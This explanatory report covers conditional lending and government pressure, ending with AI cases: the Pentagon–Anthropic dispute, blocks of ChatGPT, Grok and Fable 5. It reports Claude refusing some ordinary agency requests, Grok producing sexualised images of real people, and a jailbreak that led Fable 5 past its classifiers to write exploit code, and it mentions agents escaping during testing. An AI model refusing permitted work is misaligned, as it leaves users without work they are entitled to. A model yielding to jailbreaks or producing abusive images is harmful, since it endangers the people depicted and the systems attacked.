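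That is a large effect, though a fall in capital inflows does not reduce a country's income by the same amount. The method also cannot fully rule out that something else, such as a banking scandal, both led to the listing and frightened investors. Other studies find smaller effects or none. Collin, Cook and Soramäki (2016) studied international payment messages between banks and found that listed countries received up to 10% fewer payments but sent as many as before. Balakina, D'Andrea and Masciandaro (2017) found no general effect of listing on bank flows. The cost of being listed is probably real but varies a lot between countries.

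### Compliance on paper

Passing a law against financing terrorism is much easier than finding and convicting the people who do it. In 2022 the FATF reported that 52% of the countries it had assessed had adequate laws and structures for identifying the real owners of companies, but only 9% met its standard for making them work in practice. Morse's main result is about the adoption of laws, so it may be weak evidence about whether terrorists found it harder to raise money.

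To test whether firms followed the rules in practice, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers for their book *Global Shell Games* (2014) and emailed thousands of firms around the world that set up companies for clients. Almost half of the firms that replied did not ask for proper identification, although international standards required it. But firms in tax havens followed the rules more often than those in rich countries such as the United States. The FATF had put several havens on an earlier blacklist in 2000, so outside pressure may have changed what firms there did as well as what the law required.

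Pakistan's record is also mixed. It left the grey list in 2015 but was back on it in 2018, which suggests that its first round of reforms had not lasted or had not gone far enough. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted Hafiz Saeed, founder of the militant group Lashkar-e-Taiba, of financing terrorism, less than three years after Pakistan had released him from house arrest. The conviction was more than a formal change, but a government can prosecute one famous man without dismantling his organisation. Pakistan left the list again in October 2022, after completing a 34-item plan.

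Governments can also use the FATF's demands as an excuse. In December 2020 Turkey passed a law that it presented as a response to the FATF. One provision allowed the interior ministry to suspend charity officials whom prosecutors had charged with terrorism offences. Human rights groups objected that Turkey often brought such charges against peaceful critics. The FATF still grey-listed Turkey in 2021.

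### Conditions on companies' projects

Governments are the borrowers or targets in all these cases, but lenders also attach conditions to companies' projects. The International Finance Corporation (IFC), the World Bank's arm for lending to private companies, has eight Performance Standards, which cover subjects such as pollution, working conditions and the treatment of people displaced by a project. In 2003 ten commercial banks adopted the Equator Principles, which apply the IFC's standards to large projects such as dams, mines and pipelines. More than 120 financial institutions have since joined.

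A bank that follows the principles first sorts projects by risk. For the riskiest, an independent consultant reviews the company's plans before the loan and the company's conduct afterwards. Covenants in the loan contract require the company to follow an environmental and social plan and to report on it at least once a year. If the company breaks a covenant, the bank first works with it on a remedy. If that fails, the bank may declare a default and may then demand repayment.

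The weakest part of this system is the supervision of the banks. The association that runs the principles can remove a bank for failing to report, but it does not inspect individual loans. A bank has little reason to look hard for breaches, because a default would endanger its own money. Banks can also leave easily, as JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Wells Fargo did in 2024.

The IFC has a stronger check, an ombudsman who investigates complaints from people affected by its projects. The IFC agreed to lend $30 million to Dinant, a Honduran palm oil company, and paid out half in 2009. The ombudsman later found that the IFC had not responded adequately to reports of killings connected with land disputes around the plantations. The IFC withheld the second half, which it could do only because it had agreed to pay in instalments.

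But the ombudsman cannot force the IFC to act. In 2013 it criticised the IFC's handling of a $450 million loan for a coal-fired power station at Mundra in India. Local people said the station had damaged their fishing grounds. The IFC rejected most of the findings, and the station kept running. The fishing communities sued the IFC in the United States, where the Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that it did not have absolute immunity from lawsuits. Lower courts later dismissed the case because the events had taken place mainly in India.

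### What studies find on the ground

There is more research on the banks that adopt the Equator Principles than on the places where they finance projects. *Banking on the Equator* (Scholtens and Dam, 2007) found that banks that had joined were larger and had stronger social and environmental policies than those that had not. This is another selection effect. If projects financed by member banks cause less harm, that may be because careful banks join, and they might have been just as careful without the principles.

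Evidence on conduct comes mostly from individual complaints and audits. It includes few projects that went well, because people rarely complain about projects that do no harm. In an audit of the IFC's investments in banks and funds that lend to other companies, the ombudsman found that the IFC had no systematic way of knowing whether its environmental requirements reduced harm at those companies. The principles have clearly made lenders ask for more assessments and plans, but nobody has shown convincingly how much they change what happens at a typical project.

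### Monitoring, waivers and other sources of money

A lender can check a numerical target more easily than a reform, but only if the borrower reports the figures honestly. Mozambique's government hid more than $1 billion of state-backed loans from the IMF, which suspended its lending in 2016 after the press revealed them. The Financial Action Task Force relies less on a country's own reports because it sends inspectors before removing the country from its grey list. Under the Equator Principles, the company being checked usually pays the consultant who checks it. A lender that wanted to know whether a company had tested its products would do better to choose the inspector itself and give the inspector access to the tests.

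How often a lender forgives a breach depends on its own interests. IMF shareholders may want to protect an ally, aid officials want to spend their budgets, and commercial banks want the borrower to stay in business and repay them. The last two motives affect the FATF's grey list less, because the FATF has lent nothing and loses nothing if a country stays on the list, but its members can still bargain over who is listed. Each bank also decides for itself how to respond to a listing, so a country cannot escape the consequences by persuading one lender to grant a waiver.

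A lender can threaten a smaller loss when the borrower can get money elsewhere. Suppose a company has borrowed $1 billion at 7% to build an AI data centre, and could replace the loan at 8% from a lender with no conditions. Losing the first loan would cost it $10 million a year, plus the fees for arranging the second. In the compliance condition, L is this replacement cost, not the $1 billion.

The Dakota Access oil pipeline shows that a lender's departure can matter little once a project has its money. Seventeen banks lent $2.5 billion for the pipeline, which the Standing Rock Sioux opposed because it would cross under their water supply. ING and some other banks sold their shares of the loan in 2017 after protests, but the project kept the money and oil began to flow that year. By contrast, the Agua Zarca dam in Honduras lost its main foreign lenders after the 2016 murder of Berta Cáceres,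 who had led the opposition to it. Construction stopped, and the company did not find new lenders.

Competition from new lenders can lead existing lenders to attach fewer conditions to their own loans. Hernandez (2017), in *Are New Donors Challenging World Bank Conditionality?*, studied African countries and found that the World Bank attached significantly fewer conditions to its loans when a country also received Chinese aid. The Bank may have relaxed its terms to keep its borrowers.

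An alternative to conditional finance can also lose its value quickly. In 2004 Angola was negotiating with the IMF, which wanted it to account for its oil revenue more openly. China's export bank then offered Angola $2 billion, to be repaid in oil, and the IMF talks ended without an agreement. Oil prices collapsed in 2008, and in 2009 Angola accepted an IMF loan with conditions that included more open accounts for its state oil company.

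## What happens when governments attach conditions to their own spending?

A national government can attach conditions to its domestic grants and purchases as well as to its foreign loans. Many of the states, universities and companies that receive the domestic money would struggle to replace it. The United States has used such conditions to raise the drinking age and to restrict dangerous biological research. In 2026 it also used its purchasing power to press an AI developer to remove safeguards.

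### Highway money and the drinking age

American states set their own drinking ages, and in 1984 fewer than half had chosen 21. Teenagers were driving across state lines to drink legally and crashing on the way home. Congress responded with the National Minimum Drinking Age Act, which President Reagan signed in July 1984. A state that let people under 21 buy alcohol would lose 5% of certain federal highway funds in the financial year starting in October 1986, and 10% the year after. Congress later made the 10% loss permanent.

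All but about eight states complied before the first deductions, so most of the changes came before any state lost money, as the selection effect would predict. Wyoming was the last to comply, when its new limit took effect in July 1988. A state that complied late could recover money withheld up to September 1988, but not money withheld after that.

The demand suited this kind of pressure because officials could check compliance by reading a state's statute, a legislature could comply with a single vote, and nobody else would replace the highway money. But the federal law was not the only cause of the change, since many states were already raising their drinking ages under pressure from groups such as Mothers Against Drunk Driving. Puerto Rico, a territory covered by the same law, kept its drinking age at 18 and accepted the loss of highway money.

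It is less clear that the threat saved lives. In *Does the Minimum Legal Drinking Age Save Lives?*, Miron and Tetelbaum (2009) found that any national fall in road deaths came from states that had raised the drinking age before the federal government pressed them to. Other researchers credit the higher age with a large reduction in deaths. If Miron and Tetelbaum are right, domestic support mattered more than the condition, as it seems to have with World Bank loans.

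South Dakota, which let 19-year-olds buy weak beer, challenged the law and lost by seven votes to two in *South Dakota v. Dole* (1987). The Supreme Court held that Congress may attach conditions to grants if the spending serves the general welfare, the conditions are clear and they relate to the purpose of the programme. Congress may not use the conditions to make states violate the Constitution, or offer so much money that states are in effect compelled to accept. Justice O'Connor dissented because she thought the drinking age had too little to do with building roads.

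The Court considered the loss of 5% of the highway funds a mild inducement. In 2012 it found a condition too coercive for the first time. Congress had threatened to take away all of a state's existing funding for Medicaid, the health programme for people with low incomes, unless the state expanded the programme. States stood to lose more than 10% of their budgets on average, whereas South Dakota had risked less than 0.5% of its budget. The Court has not said where between those figures a condition becomes too coercive.

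### Grants for dangerous research

In gain-of-function studies, scientists alter a pathogen to learn what it might become able to do, for example by making bird flu spread through the air between mammals. This research may help scientists prepare for a pandemic, but an accident could start one. In October 2014, after several accidents at federal laboratories, the Obama administration paused new funding for studies expected to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. It also asked scientists with other funding to stop such studies voluntarily.

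The pause halted 21 projects supported by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research. The NIH later exempted ten of them, five on influenza and five on MERS. Officials could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security, which made sense for studies meant to help develop vaccines or treatments. But the NIH had also chosen to fund the projects, so it was partly judging its own earlier decisions.

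The government ended the pause in December 2017 and began reviewing proposals individually. A funding agency had to refer a proposal to a health department panel if the agency could reasonably anticipate that the work would create or use an enhanced pathogen capable of causing a pandemic. The panel saw only a handful of projects over the next several years. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised the health department for not explaining what "reasonably anticipate" meant. A scientist who expected no dangerous result could avoid the review.

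The case of EcoHealth Alliance, a research charity, shows how much funding conditions depend on reporting. The NIH decided that EcoHealth's work on bat coronaviruses with the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not fall under the pause, but it added a condition in 2016. If an altered virus grew more than ten times as well as the original, EcoHealth had to stop and tell the NIH at once. A progress report due in 2019 reached the NIH in 2021 and described an experiment in which mice infected with an altered virus became sicker. In January 2025, the health department barred EcoHealth from federal funding for five years. EcoHealth denied breaking the condition. Either way, the NIH had set a sensible limit but failed to chase the report it needed to check whether EcoHealth had stayed within it.

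In May 2025, President Trump extended the threat of a long funding ban to the whole field. His executive order required agencies to suspend federally funded "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and to stop funding such research in China, Iran and other countries without adequate oversight. Grant recipients who break the rules can lose their current grants and be barred from federal life-science grants for up to five years. The government may also hold a scientist's university responsible.

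That last provision greatly increases how much a university could lose. Suppose a university receives $300 million a year in federal life-science grants. Cancelling one project might cost it $500,000 a year, but a five-year ban on all the grants would cost it $1.5 billion. The university then has a strong reason to supervise its scientists. It may also forbid harmless work if it can't get a clear answer about which experiments are covered.

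In June 2025, the NIH asked grant holders to report affected projects, and by July it had identified about 40 for suspension, including studies of tuberculosis. The White House then missed its early September 2025 deadline for a replacement policy. Scientists faced the threat of severe penalties before they had settled rules to follow. This raises e in the compliance condition.

Conditions on federal funding largely do not apply to work done without it. In 2022 Boston University scientists combined the spike protein of the Omicron variant with an earlier form of the COVID-19 virus and tested the result in mice. The NIH asked why the university had not told it beforehand. The university replied that it had paid for the experiments itself and did not need federal clearance, although local authorities had approved them. The 2025 order asked for a strategy on research without federal funding,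 but the government cannot withhold money it does not provide. It has even less influence over a foreign laboratory supported by its own government.

AI developers are more like privately funded laboratories than universities, since most of their money comes from investors and customers.

### The Pentagon's terms for Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. In July 2025 the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and analysis of foreign intelligence. They forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

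That autumn the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove all of its restrictions and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept those two. In January 2026 the secretary of war, Pete Hegseth, ordered the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in all its AI contracts. He met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February and gave the company three days to agree. He threatened to designate it a supply chain risk if it refused, and to stop it from working with anyone affiliated with the department. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the restrictions. The two threats contradicted each other, because the first treated the company as a danger to national security and the second treated it as essential to national security.

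Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, more than an hour before Hegseth's deadline, President Trump told every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth then announced that no company doing business with the military could have any commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March he formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic and barred its contractors from subcontracting to the company, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

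The announcements affected far more than the $200 million agreement. Within days, agencies including the Treasury and the State Department began ending their use of Claude. One Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to another developer's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration. More than 100 business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. The company told the court that it could lose between half and all of its revenue from defence-related clients, and its 2026 revenue could fall by several billion dollars.

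### The reasons on each side

Anthropic argued that Claude was not reliable enough to choose and attack targets without human supervision, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. It also thought surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do. For example, an agency could lawfully buy scattered records about a person and have a model assemble them into a detailed picture of their life. Anthropic had offered to help make autonomous weapons more reliable, but the Pentagon did not accept, according to the *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

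The Pentagon objected to a private company deciding which lawful military operations could go ahead. Thayer (2026) defends this view in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier may criticise the government or decline its business but should not keep control over lawful uses of a system on which the military depends. The Pentagon also had practical worries. Claude had refused some requests at the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, said Anthropic's leaders had told him that the Pentagon would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to its limits, and the Pentagon worried that soldiers could die if a call went unanswered during a battle.

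Both positions have some merit. An elected government answers to voters and courts for how it uses weapons, while Anthropic's executives do not. But the company knows more than its customers about when its model fails, and manufacturers are normally expected to warn customers about unsafe uses of their products. The Pentagon could have respected both concerns by buying another product for autonomous weapons and Claude for other work.

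### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and Washington, D.C., because Hegseth had relied on two different laws. In March a California judge, Rita Lin, temporarily blocked the president's order and Hegseth's measures. In April the appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the designation it was reviewing, judging that the financial risk to one company mattered less than the military's control over its AI suppliers during an armed conflict.

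| | Defence procurement law (10 U.S.C. § 3252) | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (41 U.S.C. § 4713) |
|---|---|---|
| Whose conduct can create a supply chain risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit |
| Decision | 27 August 2026: the designation was unlawful | 25 September 2026: the designation was lawful, by two votes to one |
| Effect | The court permanently blocked it | It remains in force while Anthropic seeks a rehearing |

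Judge Lin ruled that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. She accepted that the Pentagon could choose its own suppliers. But she found no evidence that Anthropic could alter or switch off Claude once the military had installed it, and noted that the day after the designation, Michael had told Amodei they were "very close" to agreement. The law also gave Hegseth no power to stop defence contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

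In *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the second law. The majority held that because the law covers "any person", it could apply to Anthropic without a hostile motive. It was enough, the court found, that Anthropic trains Claude and could build in limits on what Claude will do. According to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*, the majority also concluded that the Pentagon acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of its views on AI safety.

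The judges also read some of the evidence differently. The majority in Washington treated Claude's refusals at the public health agency as support for the Pentagon's fears, as Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains. Judge Lin observed that the agency had been using the ordinary commercial version and Anthropic had worked promptly to fix the problem. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented in Washington, thought the second law also required malicious intent.

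Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on 13 October. On 18 November, the government urged the court to refuse, as Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request appears to have still been pending in early December. Until the court decides otherwise, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems and out of the work contractors do for it, but other federal agencies can still buy Claude.

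### Did the pressure work?

Anthropic kept both restrictions, so the threat failed as compellence. The original agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, about 0.2% of the company's $47 billion run rate in May 2026. South Dakota gave in over a similarly small share of its budget, but only after losing in court, and raising the drinking age did not conflict with the state's basic purpose. Anthropic told the California court that dropping its limits would "erode the very purpose for which our company was founded". It may also have feared losing employees and customers who had chosen it for its caution.

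The wider boycott threatened a far larger loss but gave Anthropic little reason to comply. The government's lawyers argued that the company might secretly alter Claude to reflect its own moral judgements, whatever the contract said. Judge Lin took this as a concession that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have saved Anthropic. If so, e was close to p, and the size of the threatened loss hardly mattered. But Anthropic did not know about that argument in February, and Hegseth had offered it a way out, so its refusal is better evidence of how much it valued the restrictions.

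The government also weakened its threat by continuing to want Anthropic's products. In April, while the Pentagon was defending the designation, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new Mythos model, and the National Security Agency had reportedly begun to deploy it. The aid waivers for Pakistan had similarly made American penalties less convincing.

The company's losses are hard to estimate. Anthropic claims it missed out on billions in business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*, but no court has confirmed that figure. The company's revenue kept growing quickly, and it raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. Judge Lin's March order had blocked the broadest measures within a month, so these results are weak evidence of what a full boycott would have done.

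Anthropic is also the developer that publicly refused the terms. Hegseth said that other suppliers had never raised Anthropic's concerns, and OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. Other developers may have accepted the terms to protect their sales or because they had no objection to them, and the court record does not show which.

The appeals court's decision could discourage safeguards at companies that need military contracts more than Anthropic does. Lawyers warn in the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* that the Pentagon could now use the law against American suppliers whose restrictions conflict with its operational needs. A start-up that earned half its revenue from the Pentagon would find it much harder to keep such restrictions. A later government might use the same broad reading of the law to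 exclude a developer whose agents had escaped during testing, since the law also covers unwanted functions in a product. Whether the power discourages or encourages safeguards therefore depends on what the officials in charge want from AI developers.

### Broadband money and state AI laws

The federal government has also tried to use grants against state laws on AI. The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment programme, or BEAD, has $42.45 billion to bring fast internet to places without it. In mid-2025 Republican senators proposed giving extra broadband money only to states that paused enforcement of their AI laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the proposal from a budget bill.

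President Trump revived the idea in a December 2025 executive order. The order told the Commerce Department to identify "onerous" state AI laws and, as far as federal law allowed, to deny states with such laws the BEAD money left over after they had planned their broadband networks. About $21 billion was left over, according to *Senators Press NTIA on BEAD Non-Deployment Funds* (Keith, 2026). States had expected to spend it on things like job training and telehealth.

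By 30 September 2026 the Commerce Department had not told states how they could use most of this money. The threat therefore remained vague, and it did not stop the main state laws on frontier AI. New York's governor signed that state's act about a week after the executive order, and Illinois followed in July 2026. The Commerce Department approved Illinois's broadband plan the next month. Clark's *All 56 Federal Broadband Plans Approved. Construction Comes Next* reports that the department had held up the plan over costs. Some other states may have dropped AI bills to protect their grants, but those bills would be hard to distinguish from ones that failed for ordinary reasons.

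The states with the most ambitious AI laws often have relatively little to lose. Illinois may spend $831 million of its $1.04 billion allocation on networks, so the new threat puts about $209 million at risk. New Hampshire has about a ninth of Illinois's population but nearly $200 million at risk, and it received only $18.6 million for networks. A small state considering its first AI law would have more reason to hesitate than Illinois did.

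The condition would also be vulnerable in court. Congress created BEAD in 2021 without mentioning AI laws, so states could argue that the condition was not clear when they joined the programme. They could also argue that rules on testing AI models have little to do with broadband. Congress wrote the drinking-age condition, but the Senate had voted almost unanimously against a condition similar to this one. A state might also accept the money and dispute the conditions, as California did in November. It accepted $1.4 billion for its networks but disputed terms that could undermine its telecommunications laws, according to Neenan (2026), in *California Accepts BEAD Funding, But Disputes Trump White House Conditions*. That dispute is not about AI but about net neutrality, which requires internet providers to treat all traffic equally.

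### Safety tests in public purchasing

Governments could also attach conditions that require safeguards. The closest American example is the Office of Management and Budget's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It sets rules for civilian agencies' use of "high-impact" AI, whose output is a main basis for decisions that significantly affect people's rights or safety. An agency must test such a system before using it, assess its likely effects, monitor it and provide human oversight. It must stop using a system that does not meet these requirements, unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. The rules do not cover national security systems.

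The rules concern the agency's use of a system, so a hospital agency might test whether a model gives accurate advice about medicines but would have no duty to check whether the same model could help a terrorist make a virus more dangerous. The developer could also sell the model to other customers before the agency had finished testing it. A separate December 2025 policy requires agencies to include terms on truthfulness and ideological neutrality in their contracts for language models, but it does not require tests for catastrophic misuse.

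The Pentagon and outside cloud companies also tested each new version of Claude that Anthropic supplied, checking its security and trying it on tasks resembling real military work before approving it, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California. Anthropic did not run or supervise these evaluations, whereas borrowers under the Equator Principles usually pay their own inspectors. The Pentagon could add tests for dangerous capabilities and refuse to buy a model until it passed, but Anthropic could still release that model to the public in the meantime.

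No public computing, grant or purchasing programme appears to make funding conditional on testing a frontier model before its general release. The National AI Research Resource, an American pilot that gives researchers access to computers and data, supports projects far smaller than the training of a frontier model. A programme that did set such a condition would need to offer developers much more than the Pentagon offered Anthropic. If a six-week delay cost $541 million, as in the earlier example, a contract worth $100 million a year would have to last more than five years to cover it, even if every dollar were profit.

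## What have developers done when a government blocked a released AI model?

Anthropic lost one group of customers when it refused the Pentagon's terms, but a government that blocks a released model can take away all of a developer's customers in a country, or in the world, from the day of the order. Italy blocked OpenAI's model in 2023, Indonesia and Malaysia blocked that of Elon Musk's xAI in January 2026, and the United States blocked Anthropic's that June. Each time, the developer added safeguards and its service returned within a month.

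### ChatGPT in Italy

OpenAI released its chatbot, ChatGPT, in November 2022. On 20 March 2023 a software fault showed some users the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details. On 31 March Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, told OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data. It objected that OpenAI had no legal basis for training its models on such data, had not told people it was using their data and did not check users' ages. ChatGPT also made false statements about real people. OpenAI had 20 days to respond or risk a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its annual turnover.

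OpenAI switched ChatGPT off in Italy the same day and refunded Italian subscribers for March. It lost little revenue directly. When the Garante later fined it €15 million, OpenAI complained that the fine was nearly 20 times its Italian revenue over the relevant period, which implies revenue of roughly €800,000. The greater risk was that other countries would follow Italy. Within two weeks, regulators in France, Spain and Germany were looking into ChatGPT, and Europe's data protection authorities had set up a joint task force.

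In mid-April the Garante listed its conditions for lifting the order. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April. It had published an explanation of how it used personal data in training, given Europeans a form to object to that use, and let people ask it to delete false statements about them. Italian users had to confirm that they were at least 18, or at least 13 with a parent's consent.

A company could do all of this in two weeks, which is probably why it happened so fast. The age check initially relied on the age users gave, and ChatGPT still produced false information about people. The Garante left the hardest question, whether OpenAI could lawfully train on the data, to an investigation that lasted until December 2024. It then fined OpenAI €15 million, 20 months after service resumed, partly for training without an adequate legal basis and partly for not running a public information campaign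 the Garante had ordered. The four-week block had changed the product, but a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

The block did not stop Italians from using ChatGPT for long. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), the economists Kreitmeir and Raschky found that the output of Italian programmers on GitHub, a site for sharing code, fell by about half in the first two working days. Output then recovered, while more Italians used tools that disguise a user's location. A national block like this one is effective at putting pressure on the company but poor at keeping people from using the model.

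### Grok's sexualised images

In late December 2025, people began asking Grok, the xAI chatbot built into the social network X, to alter photographs of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexual poses. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, puts the number of sexualised images of children at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated this figure from a sample, so the true number could be higher or lower.

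On 9 January X limited Grok's image tools on the network to paying subscribers, but the limit did not apply to the separate Grok app. Indonesia blocked Grok the next day and Malaysia the day after. Regulators in both countries said the existing controls were not preventing fake pornographic images, according to Fortune's *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (2026). DW reported that Malaysia's regulator had already demanded effective safeguards from X and xAI and found their replies inadequate.

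Regulators in larger markets also acted. Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, opened an investigation into X on 12 January. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide revenue and, in the worst cases, ask a court to make internet providers block a site (Mann, 2026, *Ofcom investigates X over Grok deepfakes*). The European Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok until the end of 2026 (The Decoder, *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes*) and opened its own investigation in late January.

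On 14 January X announced that Grok would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothes, whether or not the user paid. Malaysia lifted its block on 23 January. Indonesia followed on 1 February, after X promised in writing to improve the service and obey the law, according to WFTV. Indonesian officials said they would keep checking the new measures and would ban Grok again if they found violations, as Marketing-Interactive reported.

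It is impossible to say how much of this the two blocks achieved, because the blocks and the investigations by Ofcom and California's attorney general all began within five days of each other, and X announced the new limits on the last of those days. Grok probably earned little in Indonesia and Malaysia, so the risk of losing richer markets may have influenced X more than the blocks themselves, as with ChatGPT in Italy.

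Reuters tested whether the limits worked. Nine reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded photographs of themselves and each other and asked Grok to sexualise them, often adding that the person pictured had not consented or would be humiliated. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests (82%) in mid-January and 29 of 43 (67%) in late January, so the limits were hardly working. Competing chatbots refused the same or very similar requests. Malaysia had already restored access by the second round. Grok may have behaved differently for Malaysian users, but nobody has published a comparable test from there. *UK regulator reviews X's compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026) still cited the Reuters finding in October.

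Vergnolle argues that the failure began well before January. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, X must assess the risks its service creates and reduce them. X had filed three annual reports that didn't mention Grok, one of which rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. Internal documents suggest that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. A developer that had honestly assessed the image tool before launch would almost certainly have noticed the problem.

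The formal investigations have been slow. In October Ofcom had finished gathering evidence but had not decided whether X broke the law, and any finding would be provisional until X had replied. The European case had no outcome by early December. A separate European case suggests the usual pace. The Commission fined X in December 2025 over its advertising records and researchers' access to data. It accepted X's plan to fix these problems only after mid-June 2026 and gave X another six months to carry it out, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*.

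An investigation can bring changes before it is finished. Ofcom found that some accounts could see pornography on X without proving their age, and X fixed this before any ruling. Ofcom had no power to investigate the making of illegal images in the standalone Grok app, because British law does not fully cover chatbots. But after talks with the regulator in January, xAI, now called SpaceXAI, stopped people from using that app to make or view images of real people in revealing clothes. The company later limited pornographic images in the app for people with British internet addresses, as Ofcom had asked, but did not extend those limits to countries that had not asked for them.

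### The order against Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of one model on 9 June 2026. The company considered Mythos 5 better than any other model at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, and gave it only to trusted partners who would use it for defence. Fable 5 was for the general public and had much stronger safeguards. One of the most important was a set of classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor each conversation and stop the model from answering if a request looks like part of a cyberattack.

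A week earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order asking for a voluntary scheme in which developers would give the government early access to powerful models. The order included no way to stop a release, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models*. People close to the matter told the newspaper that agencies within the Commerce Department had tested Fable 5 and approved its launch.

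Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. They reported that it got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the vulnerability. Amazon told Anthropic, and Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also raised his concerns with senior officials. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic, so it had no obvious reason to harm the company.

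A source quoted in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) said officials asked Anthropic on Friday 12 June to withdraw the model within 90 minutes. In a letter that arrived at 5:21 that afternoon, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, required a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use Fable 5 or Mythos 5, and threatened civil and criminal penalties. Business Standard reported that he cited laws on technology that an adversary's military intelligence could use but did not explain why they applied.

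Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality, and some of its own staff were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone, including Americans. Its older models stayed available.

Anthropic has not published what the 18 days cost it. The lost sales were probably bearable, since customers could fall back on the older models. The open-ended threat was worse, because Anthropic had recently filed for a share offering at a valuation of $965 billion. Bove (2026) points out in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that investors now had to consider that the government might switch off the company's models at any time.

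### The two accounts

David Sacks, a White House adviser, said the administration had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. Another official said Anthropic knew the model could be jailbroken and released it anyway, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). A couple of weeks earlier, the administration had already threatened Anthropic with export controls after learning that a foreign company with alleged ties to the Chinese Communist Party had access to an earlier Mythos model. A source close to Anthropic said it had ended that access without needing a threat.

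Anthropic says officials at first demanded that it take the model down without giving details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company called the jailbreak narrow and the vulnerabilities minor and already known. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix the problem. Nobody has published a record of the calls, so it is unclear whether Amodei refused to act or only disputed how serious the problem was.

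Anthropic's strongest argument was that the jailbreak gave an attacker nothing new. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that Anthropic's older Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 could find the same vulnerabilities. Every model Anthropic tried, including its small, cheap Haiku 4.5, could also write the same demonstration code. Yet the government did not restrict OpenAI's models. An official explained that no other model on the market exceeded the level of Mythos.

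The government's supporters can reply that a test shows only what the testers tried. If the same trick could unlock the abilities that made Mythos 5 dangerous, a demonstration on easy vulnerabilities would understate the risk. Officials told Fox Business that the trick could unlock them, and that Amazon and five other companies had reached the model's full abilities. Anthropic denies this, and says researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, agreed that both its old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

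On the public record, Anthropic has the better technical argument. It named the models it had compared, which makes its claim easier to check, and officials have not published evidence for their stronger claim. But officials had only about a day to judge a warning from a major technology company about a model already in wide use. These circumstances would justify a pause of a few days for testing more easily than an order with no end date.

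### The new classifier

Anthropic trained a new classifier to recognise the technique in Amazon's report. On 26 June the government let more than 100 American companies and agencies use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June it lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 was publicly available again the next day. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* reports that Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for and deal with security risks in the models.

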